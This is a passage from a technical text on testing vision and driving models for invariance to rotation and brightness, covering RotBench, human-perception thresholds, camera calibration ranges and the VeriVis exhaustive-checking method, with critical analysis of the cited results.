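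The strongest results so far concern handwritten digits, the only images for which networks with large guaranteed ranges existed at the time. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) extended the work to photographs. Their method starts from one photograph and moves towards another in small steps, choosing each step so that the network's confidence hardly changes. In one run, a goose gradually became a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 still classified the image as a goose with high confidence. They tested every pairing of five photographs on a normally trained network and on one trained to withstand pixel noise, and the method worked on both networks.

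These pictures are weaker evidence of excessive invariance than they seem. The last picture in the series looks like the terrier photograph but contains small, carefully chosen changes. If we start from the terrier instead, those changes made the network call a dog a goose, which is ordinary oversensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, in general, a misclassified picture can count as either fault, depending on the picture it is compared with. The digits are less ambiguous, because a proof explains why the network's label for them didn't change.

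For cars, a more likely source of excessive invariance is carelessly prepared training data. Many training programs mirror pictures at random and keep the label, which is harmless for cats but teaches a network that left and right arrows are the same. The fix is to change the label along with the picture, as NVIDIA did with steering. A test set should also include pairs of pictures whose outputs must differ, because a model that ignores arrows would pass every invariance test on them.

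### How far a picture has turned

Some outputs should change by exactly the angle through which the input is turned. If a program estimates how far a picture is from upright, turning the picture another 90 degrees should add 90 degrees to its answer. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RotBench* by showing vision-language models photographs turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asking for the angle. They excluded pictures that look much the same at every angle. The table gives the results for a set of 50 photographs, where guessing would score 25%.

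| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86% | 88% | 80% | 86% |

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could apparently tell that a picture lay on its side but not which way it was turned. If a model always recognised a sideways picture but guessed between 90 and 270 degrees, its scores for the two angles would add up to 100%. GPT-5's scores do, and those of o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro come close.

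Extra training did not fix this. Niu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from near zero to about 80%, but its accuracies at 90 and 270 degrees alternated, with one improving as the other got worse.

Voting worked better. The program turns the picture by each of the four angles, asks the model about every version, subtracts the added angle from each answer and takes the majority. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognises those orientations. The method needs four runs per picture and only works if the angle is known to be a multiple of 90 degrees. It would need many more runs for a camera that could be tilted by any amount.

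The models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may do much better. *Rotated, but How Far?* suggests that the weakness persisted among open models into 2026.

### Building the relation into the model

Designers can build the right relation between input and output into a network rather than rely on training to produce it. Convolutional networks do this for position, and Salay and Czarnecki recommend them where a label should not depend on where an object is. These networks apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so when the object moves, the filter's response moves with it, which is called equivariance. The label becomes invariant only if a later step combines the responses from all positions, for example by taking the largest.

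Shifting an image often doesn't shift a network's filter responses exactly. The first three filter layers of NVIDIA's 2016 network skip every second position, so only image shifts by multiples of eight pixels move the responses exactly. The network also has no final step that discards position, and it shouldn't have one, because the correct steering depends on where the road is in the picture.

An equivariant network handles rotation by applying each filter in several orientations, such as the four quarter turns. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the four sets of responses turn with it and trade places. A last step can average the sets to make the label invariant, or keep them separate to preserve the orientation for tasks that need it.

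Averaging over rotations too early loses more than the angle. The toy four-pixel classifier had weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 for "dog". Averaging its score over four quarter turns gives each pixel a weight of 1.225, so the score stays the same when the picture turns, but also when the pixels are rearranged in any other way. Real equivariant networks avoid this by applying several layers before they average. On a square grid, their equivariance is exact only for quarter turns.

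FoCal rotates the picture to a standard pose before giving it to an unchanged classifier. If the output has a direction, such as the outline of an object, the program can then rotate the output back. This method works only as well as the program's estimate of the pose. An upside-down 6 looks like an upright 9, so no standard pose can separate them. Standardising brightness causes a similar problem in driving, because it removes the darkness that should make the car slow down.

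The mirrored road has an especially simple construction. Run any steering model f on the picture x and on its mirror image m(x), and output

$$s(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(m(x))}{2}.$$

Mirroring the picture swaps the two terms, so for any f, s changes sign as it should. A constant pull to one side cancels out. However, the method has to run the model twice for each frame, and it imposes a strict symmetry that real driving doesn't have. On an unmarked road that looks the same in the mirror, s is exactly zero, so a car in the middle of the road would stay there when it should keep right.

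## How large a change the system must tolerate

An invariance property must also specify a range, and published ranges differ widely. Pei and colleagues rotated images by up to 2 degrees, the homography paper rolled the camera by up to 5 degrees, and Engstrom and colleagues went up to 30 degrees. Pei and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both shifted brightness by up to 100 levels, but only Pei and colleagues darkened images as well as brightening them.

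The choice of range largely decides the result, so testers can narrow the range to get a pass or widen it to get a failure. A model that keeps its label for a picture over a wide range also keeps it over any narrower range within it, so the share of pictures that pass cannot rise as the range grows. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 76% of upright photographs correctly, but only 45% were labelled correctly at every tested angle up to 30 degrees. If the test had stopped at 2 degrees, the second figure would have been between 45% and 76%.

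A car camera could plausibly sit two degrees crooked. A carelessly held phone could be tilted thirty degrees, but a car camera tilted that far would have a loose mount. A brightness shift of 100 is harder to justify because its effect depends on the frame. It erases the lane line on a pale road, but may make the road easier to see in an underexposed frame.

### A range based on human eyesight

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically defined which changes count as small. They proposed that a model should withstand any change that doesn't alter what a person perceives.

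The researchers first used a formula instead of people to judge whether a change was visible. For one street photograph, the formula rated random noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such figures, this variance means a typical change of about 66 levels out of 255. Most people would surely notice that, so the formula seems a poor substitute for human judgment. Much weaker noise, with a variance of 0.001 (about 8 levels), made the object detector YOLO v4 mistake a street sign for a traffic light.

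Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, tested about 2,000 people instead. They still needed a formula to measure how strongly each picture had changed, because a setting such as "plus 100" has different effects on different pictures. They based it on visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's information survives in the changed one. A VIF of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a value above 1 means that the picture improved. The visual change is

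$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In their examples, a car photograph with altered brightness has a visual change of 0.507, and a badly blurred one has 0.985.

They chose which kinds of change to test using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision. Each entry names a part of the process, such as the light source or the camera, one of its properties, and a way that property can go wrong. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus. They removed entries that a single edited picture cannot represent, such as those about timing, which left 954. Of the 50 image changes in two software libraries, 45 matched one of these entries, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They kept one change for each of the eight checklist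 entries that these 31 covered.

The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern between pictures limited further processing in the brain. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight changes, five people judged each of 1,000 changed photographs from ImageNet and five judged each original, giving 80,000 answers in total. A second experiment applied four of the changes to CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels square.

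The researchers sorted the pictures by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often the answer for a changed picture matched the answer for the original.

| Change | Photographs, accuracy | Photographs, consistency | 32-pixel pictures, accuracy | 32-pixel pictures, consistency |
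|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

The paper's text and table give different thresholds for the brightness of photographs. The text gives 0.80 for accuracy and 0.86 for consistency, so a photograph with a visual change of 0.84 is outside the accuracy range according to the text but inside it according to the table.

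Most of the thresholds are high, so people could still recognise a car after losing much of the information that VIF measures. Existing tests don't match these limits. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of damaged photographs, applies each change at five fixed strengths. Hu and colleagues found that these strengths covered a wider range than people can tolerate for brightness, but a narrower one for noise, blur and frost.

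The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose people are right about 95% of the original pictures. In a group of 1,000 answers, a fall to about 94% is statistically significant, but in a group of 50, accuracy has to fall to 88%. In a smaller experiment, people would therefore tend to seem tolerant of larger changes.

### From a threshold to a pass or a fail

Hu and colleagues use the thresholds in two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on changed pictures as on the originals:

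$$m(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge m_0.$$

Here m₀ is the accuracy on original pictures, t_c is the human threshold for accuracy, and the left side is the model's accuracy on pictures changed by no more than that. Prediction-preservation does not need the correct labels:

$$s(\Delta_v \le t_p) \ge s(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon).$$

Here s is the share of pictures that keep their label after the change, t_p is the human threshold for consistency, and ε is small enough that only the least changed pictures fall below it.

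In a small example, ResNet-50 labels one of three car photographs correctly. Each photograph has two versions with altered brightness, and the network also labels a third of these correctly, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It gives the same label as on the original photograph to all three of the milder versions, but to only five of the six altered versions overall, so it fails prediction-preservation.

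Prediction-preservation is close to the invariance property, but it concerns an average over pictures and compares the model's behavior across the whole range of changes with its behavior under the faintest ones. If a model keeps only 90% of its labels after the faintest changes, it needs to keep only 90% over the whole range, so a model can pass despite being unreliable under even the faintest changes.

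The full test for ResNet-50 under random noise uses the threshold of 0.91 for both requirements. The program draws 200 batches of 50 photographs and adds noise of random strength, keeping the visual change within the threshold. The network's accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy versions, a shortfall of 0.0045. The standard deviation of the shortfall, calculated from the variation between batches, was 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less:

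$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 = 0.0145 > 0.$$

ResNet-50 fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the shortfall was 0.0011 and the standard deviation 0.0045, which gives 0.0085.

This test is almost impossible to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, but ResNet-50 could improve by at most 0.47 points before reaching 100%. The test is this strict because its formula uses the variation between single batches of 50 pictures, and the average of 200 batches varies about 14 times less. With the smaller figure, ResNet-50 still fails, at 0.0052, but a slightly better model could pass.

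None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training data that didn't cover the human range, but the strictness of the test probably contributed. One classifier, ANT_SIN, kept 99.3% of its labels after the faintest brightness changes and 99.8% over the full range, but still failed.

| Classifier and change | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, changed |
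|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs, brightness | 99.56% | 99.17% |
| Standard network, 32-pixel pictures, brightness | 99.47% | 96.90% |
| RLAT, 32-pixel pictures, contrast | 99.36% | 91.33% |

The losses were small on photographs but not on 32-pixel pictures. The accuracy figures include correct "not a car" answers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and if the test pictures came evenly from all of them, a program that never reported a car would score 90%. RLAT could therefore have missed many cars and still scored 91.33%.

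Hu and colleagues argue that the two requirements detect different faults. This is true in principle, because a change can correct one mistake while causing another, which leaves accuracy the same. But their main example is doubtful. Under JPEG compression, one 32-pixel classifier ranked second of seven for correctness-preservation and last for prediction-preservation. In the same results, RLAT's accuracy fell by 4.8 points, so at least 4.8% of its labels must have changed, but the table gives only about 2.3%. The consistency figures for these two classifiers may have been switched, since switching them back removes most of the conflict.

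### Rotation and the visual-change measure

None of the eight changes is a rotation. Hu and colleagues concentrated on changes that degrade a picture and left aside those that equivariance can describe. Their earlier paper does include rotation, and gives the example of a detector that should still recognise a pedestrian in a slightly rotated picture. It also explains that requirements can differ between the outputs of one detector. If an object moves across the picture, its bounding box should move by the same amount, but its label and the size of the box should stay the same, and no other detection should appear or disappear.

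The 2022 definitions can cover object detection too, using a detector's average precision instead of classification accuracy, but the experiments covered only classification.

VIF, the visual-change measure, is unsuitable for rotation. It assumes that a change acts locally, like a loss of contrast combined with random noise, whereas rotation moves the content. Even a 2-degree turn can move pixels near the left and right edges by about 5 rows. If there are horizontal stripes 5 pixels wide there, light stripes land where dark ones were. VIF would probably show a large loss of information, although a person would see the same stripes. It might also give similar scores to turns of 20 and 170 degrees, which would make it useless for finding a threshold.

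The rest of the method would still work. A tester could sort the turned pictures by angle instead and find the angle at which people start to make more mistakes. In *RotBench*, people correctly identified the orientation of photographs at least 97% of the time at every quarter turn. They could hardly have done this without recognising what the photographs showed, though people might not recognise some upside-down objects in a glance of 200 milliseconds.

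If people can recognise a car at nearly any angle, a range based on human eyesight would include most rotations. That is more than a camera fixed to a car needs, and it would exceed the 30-degree limit for distant triangular signs.

### Objections to the human standard

People see poorly at night, so a standard based on their eyesight may be too low for a car with better sensors. Hu and colleagues describe human performance as the minimum to expect, which partly answers this objection. But a car that meets the minimum may still miss an unlit pedestrian whom its camera could have detected. The experiment also didn't measure night vision, since the participants looked at digitally altered photographs on a screen.

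Hu and colleagues acknowledge that others may find the standard too high, but they keep it so that the comparison between people and machines is fair. They suggest that models might meet it if trained on pictures from the whole range that humans tolerate, and leave that for future work.

Drivers also usually watch the road ahead for much longer than 200 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels only 4 metres. Hu and colleagues limit the viewing time to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but people would probably tolerate larger changes if they had longer to look, so the limit makes the required range smaller. Their participants also knew that the question was always about a car, which makes recognition easier than noticing an unexpected object on the road, and so makes the required range larger. It isn't clear which effect matters more.

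The thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of images. For frost, the accuracy threshold is 0.84 on photographs and 0.61 on 32-pixel pictures. Hu and colleagues say the results can be reused for similar images, such as road scenes from the same area taken with cameras of the same quality. To test this, they repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no meaningful difference from the full results. This is weak support because each subset contains most of the full set, and all the images came from one collection.

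Repeating the experiment for a new camera would at least take little time. For each kind of change, the participants spent a total of 1,000 seconds looking at altered pictures (5,000 views of 0.2 seconds each). Hu and colleagues estimate that labelling a typical training set takes 600,000 seconds. The 1,000 seconds exclude the time people take to answer and their views of the original pictures, but the difference would still be large with those included.

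The experiments also gave every setting of a change the same probability, but real conditions vary from place to place. As Hu and colleagues point out, heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. An engineer cannot use human eyesight to work out how often a car will drive in snow or how crooked its camera may be.

### Ranges from the installation and the operating conditions

Engineers can work out which changes a particular car's camera will encounter. These changes depend partly on how the camera is installed and partly on the operational design domain, which is the road, light, weather and speed conditions in which the system is meant to work.

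Owners of openpilot, a driver-assistance program from comma.ai, install the camera themselves. The *comma four Setup Guide* tells them to centre the mount on the windscreen, since otherwise the car will not centre itself in its lane, but it gives no limit in degrees. For cars with steeper windscreens, comma.ai also sells replacement mounts for its comma 3X device, angled at 8 degrees so that the mount, rather than the software, compensates for the slope of the glass.

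After installation, openpilot estimates the camera's direction while the car drives. An older introduction, *What is openpilot?*, states that small errors in pitch (up or down) and yaw (left or right) should not affect its performance. It doesn't mention roll (tilt to one side). According to *selfdrive.locationd package*, a page of comma.ai's code documentation from 2024, the software could estimate roll but assumes it is zero and does not correct the picture for it. The network therefore receives the full rotation from a crooked mount. In practice, this design requires rotation invariance over a range that depends on how carefully the owner fits the device.

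Tesla publishes a limit in degrees, though it is for the forward camera's pitch. Technicians check that the camera's aim falls between lines marked +1 and −3 degrees, and fit an adjustable mount if it does not, according to Tesla's service instructions. For cameras that are already adjustable, a Tesla (2023) procedure uses a special wrench, and one full turn changes the pitch by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. The car then calibrates its cameras while a person drives. This typically takes 20 to 25 miles, according to Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras*, and is quicker on a straight road with clear lane markings. Some Autopilot features are unavailable until calibration finishes.

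Even 1 degree of camera pitch can matter. A program might estimate the distance to a point on a flat road from how far below the horizon the point appears. For a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a point 30 metres ahead is about 2.3 degrees below the horizon. If the program is wrong about the pitch by 1 degree, it will place the point at 21 or 53 metres, depending on the direction of the error. The program should therefore use the measured pitch to correct its estimate, rather than be required to give the same output at every pitch. The network or program then has to tolerate only the error that remains after calibration.

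Cameras need recalibration after they leave the factory. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a set of driving-software tools, says that mechanical forces and temperature can move a camera, and calls continuous self-calibration mandatory. For the front cameras the manual lists, NVIDIA's method estimates roll as well as pitch and yaw.

An engineer can calculate the range of rotation from the error in the camera's mounting and the lean of the car. Suppose the mount may be crooked by 1 degree and the car's body leans by up to 2 degrees in bends. If nothing corrects the roll, the range should be −3 to 3 degrees. If calibration measures the mount's roll to within 0.2 degrees and the software corrects for it, the range becomes −2.2 to 2.2 degrees. Pei and colleagues' limit of 2 degrees would be slightly too small for both designs, and 30 degrees would be far too large.

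A range for brightness is harder to calculate, but the operating conditions help to set it. If the system has to work in tunnels, the engineer can record frames at tunnel exits and measure how far the exposure is off and for how long. The company's help page, *comma support*, lists conditions in which openpilot's steering may not work properly, including heavy rain, fog, sharp curves, an incorrectly mounted device, and bright light from the sun or oncoming headlights.

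Leaving such conditions out of the domain makes an invariance property easier to satisfy, but the car will still encounter them. Excluding a low sun from the tests is reasonable only if the system can detect the glare in time, or if the driver can take over. Comma.ai relies on the driver, who must watch the road at all times and be ready to correct the steering.

Even when the range of changes is based on the car, a person must still judge whether the correct output stays the same within it, because the installation and operating conditions determine only which pictures the camera will produce. A 3-degree roll is small enough for the correct steering angle to stay the same. If headlights wash out a frame so completely that no person could find the lane, the frame doesn't contain enough information to choose a steering angle, however often this happens on real roads. The system should then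 detect the problem and rely on earlier frames or other sensors, slow down, or alert the driver.

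## Checking every distinct transformed image

A range of −3 to 3 degrees contains infinitely many angles, so a tester cannot try them all. But a digital picture is a grid of whole numbers, and many slightly different angles produce exactly the same picture. In 2017, Pei and colleagues used this fact to build VeriVis, a program that lists every different picture a transformation can produce and runs the model on each one. Any picture that violates the property gives the tester an example to look at. If there are none, the model is locally safe for the original picture over that range.

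VeriVis needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial services that keep their networks secret.

### From a range of angles to a list of pictures

Brightness is the easy case because pixel values are whole numbers, so adding 30.2 and rounding gives the same image as adding 30. Adding amounts from −100 to 100 produces only 200 changed images, whatever the image size. Multiplying by a gain produces more, because different pixel values change at different gains. As the gain increases, a value of 200 changes before a value of 50. For gains from 0.5 to 2, Pei and colleagues count 32,512 values to test, again for any image size.

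Nearest-pixel rounding moves each rotated pixel to the grid position whose square cell contains it, so the rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses into another cell. Pei and colleagues call the angles where this happens critical values.

The smallest example is a picture 3 pixels square with its centre at (0, 0). A turn by an angle θ moves the pixel at (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). If the turn is less than 30 degrees, the new position rounds back to (1, 0). At 30 degrees the pixel reaches its first cell boundary, at (0.866, 0.5), and rounds up to (1, 1). It reaches the next boundary at 60 degrees, where the cosine has fallen to 0.5, and beyond that it rounds to (0, 1).

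If a pixel starts at (i, j) and meets a boundary at (i′, j′), the critical angle c is

$$c = \arccos\frac{i\,i' + j\,j'}{\sqrt{i^2+j^2}\,\sqrt{i'^2+j'^2}}.$$

In the example, the numerator is 1 × 0.866 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866 and both square roots are 1, so c is 30 degrees. The paper incorrectly prints the numerator as ij + i′j′, which gives 0.433 here and an angle of about 64 degrees. For a pixel that stays at (1, 0), the printed formula gives 90 degrees instead of 0.

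With the correct formula, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each pixel, find every cell boundary it can cross and calculate the angle.
2. Discard angles outside the range.
3. Merge the lists for all pixels, remove duplicates and sort the result.
4. Rotate the picture by each angle on the list, run the model and compare its output with the output for the original.

The first three steps depend only on the picture's size and the range, so the same list works for every model and every picture of that size.

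### The number of critical angles

Larger pictures have more critical angles, because they contain more pixels and the outer ones move further. Pei and colleagues show that this number grows at most as n², where n is the number of pixels. A later overview, also by Pei and colleagues, gives a looser limit of n³.

The paper's rotation counts are inconsistent. Its introduction states that a picture 299 pixels square needs at most 95,496 rotations between −2 and 2 degrees, but its results table gives 95,496 for 224 pixels square and 225,552 for 299.

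A rough count confirms the table. Over these 4 degrees, a pixel u columns and v rows from the centre moves about 0.07v columns and 0.07u rows, so it crosses about 0.07(u + v) pixel boundaries. The total for an image N pixels on a side is about 0.035N³ crossings. Any four pixels a quarter turn apart cross boundaries at the same angles, so the number of distinct angles is about a quarter of that, or 0.0087N³.

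| Side in pixels | Rough count | Number in the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,700 | 8,370 |
| 224 | 98,000 | 95,496 |
| 299 | 233,000 | 225,552 |

The close match also suggests that the mistake in the angle formula is a misprint and that the program used the correct version. In practice, doubling the side of the picture makes the list about 8 times longer, whereas the n² limit would allow 16 times.

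### Pictures between the critical angles

Mathematicians had studied these angles more than a decade before VeriVis. In *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, Nouvel and Rémila call them hinge angles and prove that a full circle contains fewer than 8m³ of them, where m is the distance from the centre to the furthest pixel. Every angle between two neighbouring hinge angles gives the same rotated picture, so a picture and its rotated copy determine the angle only to within a range. *Computing upper and lower bounds of rotation angles from digital images* uses hinge angles to find that range.

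VeriVis's procedure has a gap, which can be seen from Nouvel and Rémila's work. Pei and colleagues assume that the picture for any angle between two critical values is the same as the picture at one of the two. This is false in the 3-pixel example. If halves always round up, then at exactly 30 degrees the pixel at (1, 0) has moved to (1, 1), but the opposite pixel, now at a height of −0.5, rounds up to 0 and doesn't move until the angle passes 30 degrees. At exactly 60 degrees, one of the two has moved again and the other hasn't. The picture for the angles between 30 and 60 degrees therefore differs from the pictures at both ends, and a program that tested only the ends would miss it.

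Ordinary computer arithmetic makes this less predictable, because the computed sine of 30 degrees can come out slightly below 0.5. Nouvel and Rémila avoid the problem by storing each hinge angle as three whole numbers and never calculating a sine. They also note that there are twice as many different rotations as hinge angles, one at each hinge angle and one in each gap. To cover them all, a tester should also test one angle from every gap, which doubles the work.

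The missing pictures probably matter little in practice. They differ from their neighbours on the list in only a handful of 50,176 pixels, so the difference would matter only if a model were already very close to a violation. But a claim to have checked every picture is false if any are missing, and the correction is easy.

### Violations in networks from 2017

Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers and four steering models: Rambo, which Tian and colleagues also tested, and three open-source versions of NVIDIA's Dave design. They used ten pictures for each property, testing the classifiers for 1-safety and the steering models with a tolerance of 0.1.

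| Model | Brightness violations, of 200 | Rotation violations | Maximum number of rotations | Share of rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39.4 | 8,782.8 | 95,496 | 9% |
| VGG-19 | 42.3 | 25,307.7 | 95,496 | 27% |
| MobileNet | 23.2 | 11,459.3 | 95,496 | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 9,757.8 | 95,496 | 10% |
| Xception | 21.6 | 10,603.8 | 225,552 | 5% |
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 45,642.8 | 225,552 | 20% |
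| Rambo | 89.7 | 7,818.5 | 106,722 | 7% |
| Dave-orig | 35.6 | 1,207.0 | 8,370 | 14% |
| Dave-norminit | 79.0 | 1,722.2 | 8,370 | 21% |
| Dave-dropout | 56.1 | 372.8 | 8,370 | 4% |

The violation counts are averages per picture. Some violations were severe. Rambo steered almost straight ahead on one frame, but 25 degrees to the right when the brightness of that frame was changed. MobileNet's top label for a photograph changed from "stage" to "jellyfish" after a rotation of at most 2 degrees.

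Ten pictures are too few to rank the models, and the averages don't show whether the violations were spread over all ten or concentrated on a few. All these networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the counts are not a guide to current systems.

Some steering models did worse when the image was multiplied by a gain. Their outputs violated the property at 18% to 57% of the 32,512 gains.

Pei and colleagues also sent brightened and darkened pictures to five commercial services. Out of 200 brightness settings per picture, the average number of violations ranged from 25.4 for Clarifai to 100.5 for Microsoft. Some of these may be harmless, because the services return broad tags and several can be correct at once. In one example, blurring a picture changed Clarifai's top tag from "scissors" to "business". They did not test rotation on these services. At $0.001 per query, testing 200 brightness settings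 cost 20 cents per picture, but testing 95,496 rotations would have cost about $95.

Dave-orig's average number of rotation violations rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1 when the rotation limit rose from 2 to 3 degrees. (The main table gives 1,207 for the same model at 2 degrees, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The number of angles grows in proportion to the range, so the extra degree on each side added about 4,200 angles. It also added about 2,200 violations, which means the model failed at more than half of the added angles. This is a higher failure rate than at the angles a 2-degree test covers.

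### Sampling and gradient search

For some changes, the violations follow a simple pattern. In one example, MobileNet failed whenever the program blurred the picture over a square more than 6 pixels wide. A tester could find that limit with a few trials. For brightness, Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern. A picture could pass at one setting, fail at the next and pass again, so passing at +40 and +50 is little evidence that it would pass at +45.

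A few random trials often find common violations. If 43 of 200 settings fail, ten random settings include at least one failure about 91% of the time, but if only one setting fails, the chance drops to 5%. Exhaustive checking is therefore most useful for finding rare violations and for showing that no violations exist.

The same limit applies to the 31 angles that Engstrom and colleagues tested. They call their method exhaustive because it tries every combination on a grid, but the angles on that grid are 2 degrees apart. VeriVis tests tens of thousands of angles between −2 and 2 degrees.

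Pei and colleagues also compared VeriVis with a gradient search. The search uses the network's weights to calculate which small change in brightness would most increase the network's error, makes that change and repeats. On MobileNet and Dave-orig, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as the gradient search. One likely reason is that a gradient describes only how the error changes near the current brightness. If the error rises and falls irregularly as the picture gets brighter, the search can stop at a small peak and never reach the brightness levels that cause failures.

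The ratio of 64.8 overstates the practical advantage, because one violation is enough to refute the property and a gradient search can stop once it finds one. A fairer measure would be how many pictures with violations the gradient search missed. The paper doesn't report that number, but it was probably large. If the averages in the main table apply here, dividing them by 64.8 gives 0.36 violations per picture for MobileNet or 0.55 for Dave-orig, so whichever of the two models produced the ratio, the search must have found nothing on at least four of the ten pictures. There is also little reason to use a gradient for brightness, since VeriVis took only 5 seconds on a laptop to try all 200 settings on VGG-19.

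### Retraining on the violations

Each violation is a picture whose intended label the tester already knows, so developers can add it to the training data. Pei and colleagues did this with VGG-16 for blurring, brightness and shifts, then counted violations on ten random pictures. Violations fell by up to 60.2% when the added pictures came from photographs other than those ten.

That is the best of three results, and none of them concerns rotation. If the brightness violations fell by 60.2%, about 16 of 200 settings would still fail on an average picture. Pei and colleagues don't report the retrained network's accuracy on unchanged pictures, which training on altered pictures can lower.

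Combining several models is another possible remedy, but a large fraction of the pictures that caused errors in one classifier also caused errors in others. If the models fail on the same pictures, a majority vote among them will often fail too.

### Pictures that passed

The paper's abstract states that VeriVis verified the safety properties for about 31.7% of the test images on average. This figure matches the average of four results for one network, MobileNet, on 100,000 photographs:

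| Change | Versions tested per picture | Pictures with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing (middle value of the surrounding pixels) | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion (darkest surrounding value) | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation (brightest surrounding value) | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

None of the four is a brightness change or a rotation. Pei and colleagues use these two properties to introduce their method, but they don't report the share of pictures verified for either. They report that fewer pictures pass when the list of versions is longer, so the share for rotation was probably lower than 31.7%.

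Running time may explain the omission for rotation. On VGG-19, checking all rotations of one picture took 714.5 seconds. At that speed, checking 100,000 photographs would take more than two years. Checking all 200 brightness settings for the same photographs would take about six days, which is long but feasible on a laptop.

When a picture passes, the result covers only that picture and its transformed versions, not the next frame from the same camera. Pei and colleagues say in their overview that guarantees on individual inputs should "hopefully" extend to others from the same source. This is the usual assumption behind any test set, and VeriVis adds no evidence for it.

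A model can also pass the brightness and rotation checks separately and still fail when both changes are applied at once. A car may leave a tunnel while leaning in a bend, so its camera records an image that is both washed out and tilted. Pei and colleagues tested combinations of blurring, brightness and shifts on MobileNet and found more violations than the product of the counts for the separate changes. Testing every brightness setting at every rotation would require about 19 million images for each original, which would take 40 hours at VGG-19's speed.

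### The effect of interpolation

The list of rotations is finite and fairly short only because the program rounds positions. If a program blends neighbouring pixels instead, pixel values change gradually as the angle changes, so the picture can change many times before any pixel crosses a cell boundary.

If the program stores the blended picture as whole numbers, the list is still finite but much longer. If neighbouring pixels differ by 10 levels on average, a blended pixel passes through about 10 values where a rounded pixel jumps once, and its red, green and blue values change separately. Pixels a quarter turn apart also no longer change at the same angles, because their neighbours have different values. For a picture 224 pixels square, this gives roughly 12 million versions between −2 and 2 degrees instead of 95,496. Checking them all with VGG-19 would take about a day per picture.

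If the network receives the blended values without rounding, the distinct images cannot all be listed and checked. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they describe VeriVis's setting as much more restricted than their own, in which the set of rotated images is uncountable.

VeriVis itself may not always have rounded. Pei and colleagues used OpenCV to transform the pictures, and its usual rotation function blends neighbouring pixels by default. If they kept that default, the program tested blended pictures at angles chosen for rounded ones, and a pass did not cover the blended pictures at the angles in between.

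Blending is the better model for a tilted camera. Each point on the sensor collects light from a small area of the scene, so a slight tilt changes the point's value gradually. A complete check of rounded pictures proves a result about an editing operation, but a camera tilted by 1 degree will record a picture that the check didn't include.

### Exhaustive checking after VeriVis

Pei and colleagues presented VeriVis at a workshop on testing deep learning in 2019. By then, research on rotation was moving towards methods that divide the range of angles into intervals and calculate limits on each pixel's value within each interval. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) reports a result of this kind for small colour photographs and a network with 74% accuracy. It proved that the network labels 65% of the pictures correctly at every rotation from −10 to 10 degrees, accounting for interpolation.

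*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies formal proof to brightness and contrast as well. It saves work because a classifier that passes over one range also passes over every narrower range inside it. Such a proof covers fractional changes in brightness, which matter if the network receives fractional pixel values. If its input is always whole numbers, trying every setting is equally conclusive and doesn't require access to the weights.

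Exhaustive checking is therefore practical when each image has few distinct transformed versions, as with the eight views of each patch of a tissue slide. A tester could check the whole-number brightness shifts of 10,000 frames recorded by a car's camera in about 14 hours at the speed VGG-19 reached on the 2017 laptop.

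## Proving invariance over a continuous range

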